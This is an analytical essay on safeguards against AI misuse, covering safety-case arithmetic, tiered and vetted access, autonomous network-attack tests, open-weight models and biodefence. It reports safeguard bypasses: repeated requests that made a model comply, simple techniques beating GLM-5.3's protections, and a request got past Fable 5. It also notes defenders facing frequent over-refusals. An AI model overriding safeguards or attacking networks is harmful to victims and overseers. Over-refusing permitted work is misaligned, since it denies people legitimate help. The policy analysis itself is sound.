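A company can't judge whether its model is safe enough to release just from knowing that a jailbreak takes seven hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could decide using a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The example, written partly by the UK AI Security Institute, is for an imaginary company and covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

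The company has experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. It then pays testers to get answers past the safeguards and records how long they take. Bans would disrupt this work, so the company lets the testers keep their accounts and adds the time they would have needed to get new ones to the recorded time.

The next step is to estimate uplift. The expected harm per year is

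R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The company works out R with its guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no model contains the chance of success with an unguarded one, but its definitions make the intended meaning clear.)

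Safeguards affect the result by slowing the attacker down. If they triple the time each stage takes, an attacker needs three months to get as far as they would have in one month with an unguarded model. The numbers below, including ten attempts per year and 1,000 deaths from each success, are invented.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success with no model | With an unguarded model | With a guarded model |
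|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 13 | 280 | 70 |

The unguarded model adds 267 expected deaths per year and the guarded one adds 57. If the company's threshold is 30, it must improve the safeguards before release. Making the work take nine times as long would be enough, because attackers would then do no better with the model than without it.

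The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If there are five attempts per year instead of ten, the guarded model adds only 28.5 deaths and passes. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs and warn that very cautious guesses could cause false alarms.

In the model, seven hours may matter very little if a jailbreak keeps working, because someone willing to spend three months will hardly mind another day. A novice might need longer than an expert to find a jailbreak, but could also use one that somebody else has shared. Safeguards multiply the attacker's time only if the attacker has to keep starting again, so the imaginary company closes suspicious accounts and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered.

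Testing continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for gaps. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In the paper's simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, since novices needed time to make use of it. A one-month response would be much too slow against the attacker in Google's findings whose agents stole login details in under six hours. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of such fast attacks.

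## Who should get the most capable models?

A company that cannot make a model safe enough for everyone may still be able to offer it to people it has vetted. In *tiered access*, the company gives those people capabilities that it withholds from the public. To decide who qualifies, it verifies who a customer is and whether their purpose is legitimate. This is an *identity check*, which banks call "know your customer".

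In November 2026, Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms. Any paying customer can use the public one, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes. If the public form's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Flagged biology questions usually go to Opus 5. The other form, Mythos 5.2, has looser safeguards and is for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic first split a model like this in June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before that, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts, it had given Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of users.

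An honest user is better off with a weaker model's answer than with a refusal. Outside the guarded subjects, the public loses little from the split. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

Tiers can also improve the trade-off between harm prevented and benefit lost. The imaginary filter that scored 9 prevented 900 units of harm and lost 100 units of benefit. Suppose 60 of those 100 units belonged to security professionals and biologists who could pass an identity check, and that 1% of the misusers the filter stops could pass it too. If the provider exempts everyone who passes, the filter prevents 891 units of harm and loses 40 units of benefit, which raises its score to about 22. The exemption is no longer worthwhile once about 7% of those misusers get through, because the extra harm then exceeds the 60 units of benefit regained.

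Only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. Someone who gets a request past them, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, uses the restricted abilities without approval.

### OpenAI's vetted users

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen security requests. This tier suits work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, which will also write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in. Defenders need exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from the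 leading models.

OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests involving advanced attack techniques, such as getting round a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on this test because removing the outer safeguards leaves the model's own refusal training in place. OpenAI had to train a different model to remove most of the refusals. A public user who gets around the outer safeguards therefore still faces a model that refuses nearly all such requests. However, the restricted model scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to shorter and less detailed reports.

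Organisations applying must tell OpenAI about their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, and supply information that helps verify them. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Individuals must be at least 18. Users also make legal declarations, and since September 2026 individual users have needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in.

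The Red tier requires a separate approval. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, every organisation in that tier is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber but must meet a further requirement for GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model that OpenAI introduced in November (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

Because these are hosted models, the provider can withdraw access at any time. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one approved user describes losing Daybreak Blue after a day, without explanation, and another reports the same problem. This may have been a technical fault, and two complaints don't show how common it is. But a security team that loses its main tool during a break-in is in serious trouble whatever the reason.

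Providers also need records to withdraw access from the right people. Anthropic keeps conversations with its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. For businesses that don't want Anthropic to store their data, it is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records kept on the customer's own computers. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their conversations, which leaves it with less evidence if one of them misuses the model.

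### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

The need for tiers is clearest in cybersecurity, where the skills used to test one's own network can also be used to break into someone else's. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported how well OpenAI's models can attack a network. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated company network on which people or models practise attacks. Earlier ranges included a deliberate weak route for the models to find, but this one had none.

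Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models had to find a way in and take over the network without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
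|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its ranges before. Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute.

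The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do if those safeguards failed, not what an ordinary customer can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours on its network. These runs also don't show how often the models would have succeeded without the error.

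Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model's success rate on this network, under these conditions, is at least about 78%, but much weaker evidence about other networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the earlier of the two successful models on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none in the top category.

OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it meets either of two tests. The first is developing working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this level. What the models did on Zero Energy resembles the second test, but Zero Energy is a simulation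 without defenders, which makes it an easier target than a real company with a security team.

The low cost matters as much as the success rate. Under the formula pB > c + qS, a cheap attempt can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If a break-in is worth $50,000 to a gang and each attempt costs $168, one success in just under 300 attempts covers the cost of the model. The gang has other costs and may fear arrest, but with the model it could attack many more companies than a team of human hackers.

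### A head start for defenders

OpenAI prefers to give these abilities to defenders before attackers get something similar, so that defenders have time to find and repair weaknesses. Providers could instead withhold the abilities from everyone.

This works best when one repair protects many people. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of most websites. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to get past one of the browser's protective barriers, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Everyone who installs the fix benefits, including people whom OpenAI would never approve for Daybreak.

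But the head start is short. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the institute sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare. The period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability is called the *adaptation buffer*.

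Suppose defenders can find and fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After a five-month head start, 33% of the flaws are left. But if 30% of organisations have not installed the fixes, attackers still find about 53% of the openings they would have had without the head start, or about 75% if the head start is only two months. In the five-month case, getting every organisation to install the fixes would cut the 53% to 33%. That is nearly as good as finding and fixing every remaining flaw, which would cut it to 30% if the same organisations still installed nothing.

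Defenders seem to be repairing software much faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. At the time, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

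Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Yet Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The victims were organisations that had neglected basic precautions. Giving a software company a better tool for finding unknown flaws does not help a firm that has ignored a known one for years.

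Defenders may also be slower to use the tools they get. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that they have more to lose from mistakes. A hospital can't let an AI agent experiment on the system that holds its patients' records, whereas a thief loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's server. Early access is therefore most valuable to the makers of widely used software, who can test a repair before sending it to millions of machines.

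### What identity checks miss

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a security engineer at a real company, but not who will be using the account a month later.

A thief can take over the account of someone who has already passed the checks. A hardware key makes this harder, because a stolen password no longer works without the device. But many customers connect their own software to a model with an access key, which works without a login, so the device offers no protection if the access key is stolen. The hacktivist's campaign against European organisations used stolen access keys.

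Resellers hide the user in a different way, by opening accounts under acceptable names and selling access to other people. The provider then knows only the reseller. The NCSC mentions "illegal API resellers" as one source of the cheap AI behind recent attacks (an API lets software use a model). The platform that served the chikungunya researchers was also an intermediary between Anthropic and the people making the requests.

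Some resale is legitimate. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that approved partners may build its security models into their own products and services. This brings the models to organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then has to rely partly on its partners to know their customers.

An insider passes the check honestly and later misuses the access or sells it. Even if few users ever do this, at least one case becomes likely when enough people have access. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing it in a given year. With 500 users, the chance of at least one case is about 2.5%. With 50,000 users, it is about 92%. A programme meant to reach every hospital and water company needs many users, so it has to plan for some of them to misuse or sell their access.

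Front companies are the hardest to detect, especially if a state pays for them. A security service can register a firm, employ qualified engineers and take on genuine customers, and everything on the firm's application will be true except its stated purpose. Even the staff may not know the real purpose, as was the case for most of the staff at Biopreparat.

Identity checks can still be worthwhile. They use information that a classifier doesn't, so they may catch people whose requests look harmless. They also increase q, the chance of getting caught, even for misusers who pass, because the provider can give the police a name. A lone attacker with no employer and no record of security work would probably fail the check or decide not to apply. A fraud gang would have to buy or steal an account, which costs money and may alert someone, but a state usually has the resources to get around the check.

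### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, a Trump administration executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what may go to foreign countries and their citizens, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

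The withdrawal affected all users, including Americans. One of the models was Fable 5, and the other was presumably Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days.

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption, but its product notices give no reason why an export rule affected Americans as well as foreigners, so the reason has to be inferred from export law. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if that person is in California. If the department applied this principle to the models, blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including the employees of its American customers, and an ordinary subscription doesn't require proof of citizenship.

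Blocking by location would also have been easy to evade, as the chikungunya platform and the Iranian propaganda workers showed.

If this explanation is right, a rule about foreigners became a ban for everyone because there were no identity checks. A provider that had verified the citizenship of all its users could have complied more narrowly, but it would have had to collect identity documents, which thieves could steal, from millions of people who use the model for ordinary tasks. Checking only the users of a restricted tier is a reasonable compromise against misuse, though it would not have satisfied an order that also covered the public model.

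The episode also makes it harder to call the framework voluntary. A company that has seen the government force a competitor's best products off the market has a strong reason to agree to officials' requests. It is not known whether this influenced OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6.

### Power, exclusion and scrutiny

Critics of tiered access object that it concentrates power. A few companies decide who may use the most capable models, and a government that can withdraw a model can overrule them. Either could favour its friends. A company could refuse access to a rival, and a government that gets a model 30 days early could use it to attack other countries' networks as well as to test its own.

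Defenders of tiers can reply that giving everyone the same abilities would include fraud gangs and hostile states. This is a good argument for restricting access, at least while no equally capable model is free to download, but a poor one for leaving the decisions to the companies, because someone else could set the criteria. A provider could publish its reasons for refusals and let an independent body hear appeals, much as a patient can challenge an insurer's decision. The US government has been no more open than the companies. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework.

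Tiers may also shut out small laboratories and poorer countries. A rural water company may have one person who looks after the computers, and none of the lawyers and security staff who would complete an application at a large bank. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* answers part of this objection. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help in the United States and abroad. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers, but guarantees none of them access or money.

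A subsidy makes the model cheaper but doesn't make the applicant more trusted. A good security team in a country the provider doesn't serve remains excluded no matter how much money is available. The team still benefits when others fix shared software like Chrome, but it can't use the model to examine its own government's tax system or a hospital program used only in its country. The head start is wasted on those systems, and attackers will eventually have capable models to use against them.

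The remaining objection is that fewer outsiders can study a restricted model and find its faults. The Zero Energy test is a partial answer, because OpenAI let a public institute examine a model before release, with the safeguards off, and the institute published the results. But the institute belongs to the British government, and it had tested only OpenAI's models on that range. Independent academics would need similar access to check its findings.

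How much outsiders can learn about a restricted model from the public version depends on how the provider builds its tiers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, so what researchers learn about Fable's reasoning or errors probably applies to both. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to behave differently from GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who can use only Sol may miss dangers that appear in the restricted model.

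## What protects people once anyone can download the capability?

Tiered access works only while the model stays on its provider's computers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its control, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, run classifiers on their requests, ban users, or fix a safeguard after someone finds a way round it. It can't recall the model either, because other people will already have copies.

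Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can usually train it away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, testers got it to comply without any retraining by repeating the request. Filtering the training data holds up better, but only for narrow subjects.

The lack of outside control is also why many people want these models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to an AI company. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), farmers in East Africa can use a phone to diagnose a diseased cassava leaf even where there is no signal. A ban on publishing weights would take away these uses too.

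### Three months behind, or seven

The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best hosted ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, reported in May that the gap had averaged four months since January.

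The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open model matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's figure for slightly older models was four to seven months.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public questions, which would make the models look better than they are. Defenders should probably still plan for the shorter gap, since preparing too early harms them much less than preparing too late.

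### Why restriction buys time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that people confuse *frontier targets* with *fixed-capability targets*. Tracking how close AI is to outperforming people is a frontier target, because it requires following the most advanced systems. Only a few organisations can afford to train those, and the cost keeps rising, so they remain fairly easy to find. Preventing novices from engineering smallpox is a fixed-capability target, because it requires restricting a fixed level of ability. Once one laboratory has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

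Suppose that reproducing an ability costs C₀ at first, and that the cost falls by a factor of k every year. An attacker with a budget of b can afford it after

t = log(C₀/b) / log(k)

years. If the ability costs $100 million at first, the attacker has $100,000 and the cost falls tenfold each year, t is three years. A restriction that makes the ability ten times as expensive for the attacker raises t to four years. One that makes it a hundred times as expensive raises it to five. In general, multiplying the cost by m delays the attacker by log(m)/log(k) years, so no finite increase in cost keeps the ability out of reach for good while the cost goes on falling. These numbers are invented, and the attacker may not have to wait even that long, because somebody else can pay for the training and publish the weights.

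The cost of using a given ability falls too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise have to become more invasive every year while working less well.

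She concludes that restriction can give defenders time but isn't enough on its own. In her account, the adaptation buffer starts when defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders can lengthen it by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability or by predicting the ability earlier. If testers predict an ability six months before a leading model has it, and wide release comes five months after that, defenders have eleven months to prepare.

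### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A recent example is the ability to find a software flaw and build a complete, working exploit for it without human help. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model with this ability. Epoch AI agrees in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was a big jump in exploiting weaknesses in code. Anthropic gave access only to a group of companies called Project Glasswing. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*.

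The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. The company held back the weights because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. An AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release of weights for safety reasons. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that anyone could download the weights from August 28, two weeks after the announcement.

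That was 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai had added protections, but *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own guarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

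GLM-5.3 may not be fully equal to Mythos Preview. Even Abdullahi's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, claims only that it comes close. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Claude Fable 5 at finding known flaws but worse at exploiting them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No open model had done better in Irregular's tests, but the leading closed models had. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from the release of the weights, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview. So 143 days is the time until a similar ability became available, and a complete match may have taken longer.

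The model is also hard to run at home, because it needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory. But people can rent computers with that much memory, and a fraud gang could more easily afford to rent one than to hire a team of expert hackers.

### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, draw the opposite conclusion from much the same worries. In 2025 they proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users by *nonproliferation*, the approach that governments take to nuclear weapons. Toner describes its three parts:

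- **Chip security** means tracking where advanced AI chips are, to limit their spread.
- **Security of model weights** means preventing anyone from stealing or leaking models that could do catastrophic harm.
- **Safeguards** are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this. Capable AI could make attacks easier, some people will attempt them, society isn't ready, and one success could kill thousands or millions. With that much at stake, even a leaky restriction may be worthwhile, as a blunt filter can be against pathogens.

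The GLM-5.3 case shows why she doubts that the three parts are enough on their own. Chip tracking may reveal a data centre with a hundred thousand chips, but it is useless against someone with eight in a basement. Protecting Anthropic's weights from theft doesn't stop Z.ai from training and publishing its own model. The developer's safeguards mostly stop working once somebody else controls the weights.

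Supporters of nonproliferation could answer that Z.ai was free to publish only because no agreement prevented it. If the few countries able to train leading models agreed to keep those above a certain level closed, the buffer might last years. This is a fair reply, and Toner herself favours limited delays. But the agreement would need both China and the United States, and it would have to cover more companies each year as training got cheaper. The United States has not adopted such a rule even for itself. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the government's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves out open models.

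Toner also thinks the disagreement is partly a misunderstanding. When she presses people who advocate nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control. Her argument doesn't cover that worry, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

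### Using the time

In software, Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important programs. But fixing a flaw protects only against attacks that use it, and a better model may find others. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a more lasting kind of repair. Researchers had reported several ways to break out of the closed-off part of the browser that handles web pages, all using the same trick. Mozilla changed the browser's design to block that trick, and AI models that later tried it failed.

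A repair also has to reach users quickly, because it can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the program's code before most people receive the update, and the change shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. On one release, the attacker could copy files from a victim's computer if the victim just visited a web page, though the attacker would still have to get people to visit it. If a developer takes four weeks to deliver a published fix, attackers have that long to exploit the flaw, and cheap models make that time much more useful to them.

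Preparing for a disease means finding it early and slowing its spread, because defenders can't patch people the way they patch browsers. Toner's list includes disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and screening of DNA orders. She calls the list a sketch because she is not a biology specialist.

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means the response begins with one sixteenth as many people infected. One method is to test sewage, which collects traces from a whole city, including people who have not seen a doctor. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample without deciding in advance what to look for, so they could notice an organism that nobody has seen before, such as a virus that an attacker has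 altered to escape ordinary tests.

Masks and other protective equipment don't depend on knowing the organism either. If each infected person infects two others, measures that prevent slightly more than half of those infections make the outbreak shrink. People can use the equipment from the first day if it is already stockpiled, whereas a vaccine takes time to develop, test and manufacture. Governments can shorten that time by preparing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and by keeping factories and hospital trials ready to start.

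These measures hardly interfere with legitimate uses of AI. They also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they would be useful even if no deliberate attack ever happened.

### What a prepared target does to the attacker's plans

Preparation can also make an attack less likely. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, proposes that the United States reduce its enemies' confidence that a biological attack would succeed, spread widely or bring them any strategic advantage. She distinguishes this from two older methods, deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial (convincing attackers that they will fail), which she considers increasingly insufficient.

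In the formula pB > c + qS, resilience mainly lowers B, the value of success to the attacker. Suppose a state thinks an attack has a 30% chance of success and that success would be worth 1,000 units. The attack costs 100 units, and there is a 10% chance that the victim will identify the culprit and impose a penalty of 1,000 units. The state expects to gain 300 and lose 200, so it attacks. If the victim's vaccines and hospitals would halve both the damage and the benefit to the state, the expected gain falls to 150, which is less than the expected loss, so the state doesn't attack.

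The Belfer report also recommends better *attribution*, which means working out whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. This raises q, the chance of identification. In the example, doubling q from 10% to 20% would raise the expected loss to 300, which would only make the state indifferent.

This reasoning applies better to a state with political aims than to a person who wants to kill as many people as possible. That person might attack even if resilience would cut the deaths by nine tenths, though it would still save those lives. In software, resilience can deter a gang that wants ransom money, because a company that can restore its files within a day has little reason to pay.

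Preparations deter only attackers who know about them, so a government gains by showing that its stockpiles and monitoring work. Attackers may also respond by targeting a less prepared country instead, but a contagious weapon could still spread to the well-prepared one.

Biological attacks are rare, so there is little evidence of how strong the deterrent effect is. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, warn that denial alone is not enough against biological weapons. A state can hide the weapons' development inside ordinary science, and their effects may be delayed or ambiguous. Masks and monitoring are better justified by the lives they would save, with deterrence as a possible added benefit.

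### How much defenders have done

Software companies have used the buffer, but they haven't fixed all the flaws. On October 21, more than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that OpenAI's technology had discovered the flaws. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn thinks AI has made finding and fixing flaws feasible across the industry, and that getting the fixes installed is now the hard part. That fits the NCSC's finding that recent victims had neglected known weaknesses.

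Some people take the autumn's events as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. After the October disclosures he largely stood by this, though nervously, and said that "fine" might be the wrong word for such an expensive period of repairs. He expects existing risks to accelerate, without a sudden disaster.

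He may be right about the disaster. But what happened after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, because by August defenders had been repairing software for 143 days. We would also expect a quiet September if that buffer had helped.

Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But this benefit may not offset the risk, mainly because, as the same article notes, hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way gangs can.

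Biological defences seem to be much further behind. Toner judged that the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to being useful to novices. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense said in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* that language models could already give meaningful guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. In response, it made AI its sixteenth technology priority and called for investment in monitoring, diagnosis and treatments.

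The Belfer report also consists mostly of measures that are not yet in place. It recommends that Congress set binding standards for disease monitoring, create a fund to pay for it over several years, and establish a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. Some of the report's proposals would expand existing work, such as sewage testing. But many experts at a workshop held by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw the United States as more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before.

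### If an attack became cheap, fast and invisible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a harder problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by running electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and it would be impossible to ban glass, metal and electricity.

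Suppose that each year one person in ten million would carry out such an attack if they could. If 10,000 people are able to, we should expect one attack every thousand years. If a billion are able to, we should expect 100 a year, and a safeguard that stopped 99% of them would still let through one a year. A buffer helps only if there is a defence to build during it, and controls on materials help only if the attack needs more than household goods.

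Bostrom argues that such a world might survive only with much stronger global government and very effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. He leaves open whether our world is like this.

One reply is that known biological threats can't themselves be downloaded. An attacker still has to obtain materials and work in a laboratory for weeks, and other people may notice. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons. A National Academies report from March 2025, cited by War on the Rocks, concluded that biological design tools could not yet create a pandemic pathogen from scratch. That finding is 21 months old, and AI has improved a great deal since. These obstacles are a reason to use the time available, but they don't show how much time is left.

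Another reply is that an attack must be cheap, fast and invisible all at once to defeat every defence. A contagious disease may be cheap to produce and hard to trace, but it takes weeks to spread, which gives monitoring, masks and vaccines time to work. An attack on a power grid can be fast, but engineers can keep manual controls and spare parts. An attack with all three features would probably also defeat most surveillance, because police would have to recognise the plan and arrive before the attacker acted.

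The government in charge of surveillance on that scale could also use it against its opponents, much as Mali's intelligence service can use its system for monitoring SIM cards, and no outside authority would be strong enough to stop it. Someone would accept that risk in advance only if they were very confident that a black ball was coming.

None of this rules out the possibility. Toner admits that if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't like our chances. A buffer could even end without a new release, if someone finds a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking. This uncertainty is a good reason to be stricter about publishing weights than about offering hosted access. A provider that misjudges a hosted model can withdraw it the same day, as Anthropic did in June, so it can reasonably release the model with some doubts.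 A developer with the same doubts about whether its model could help someone start a pandemic should resolve them before publishing the weights.

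## What should a company do when it detects a dangerous user?

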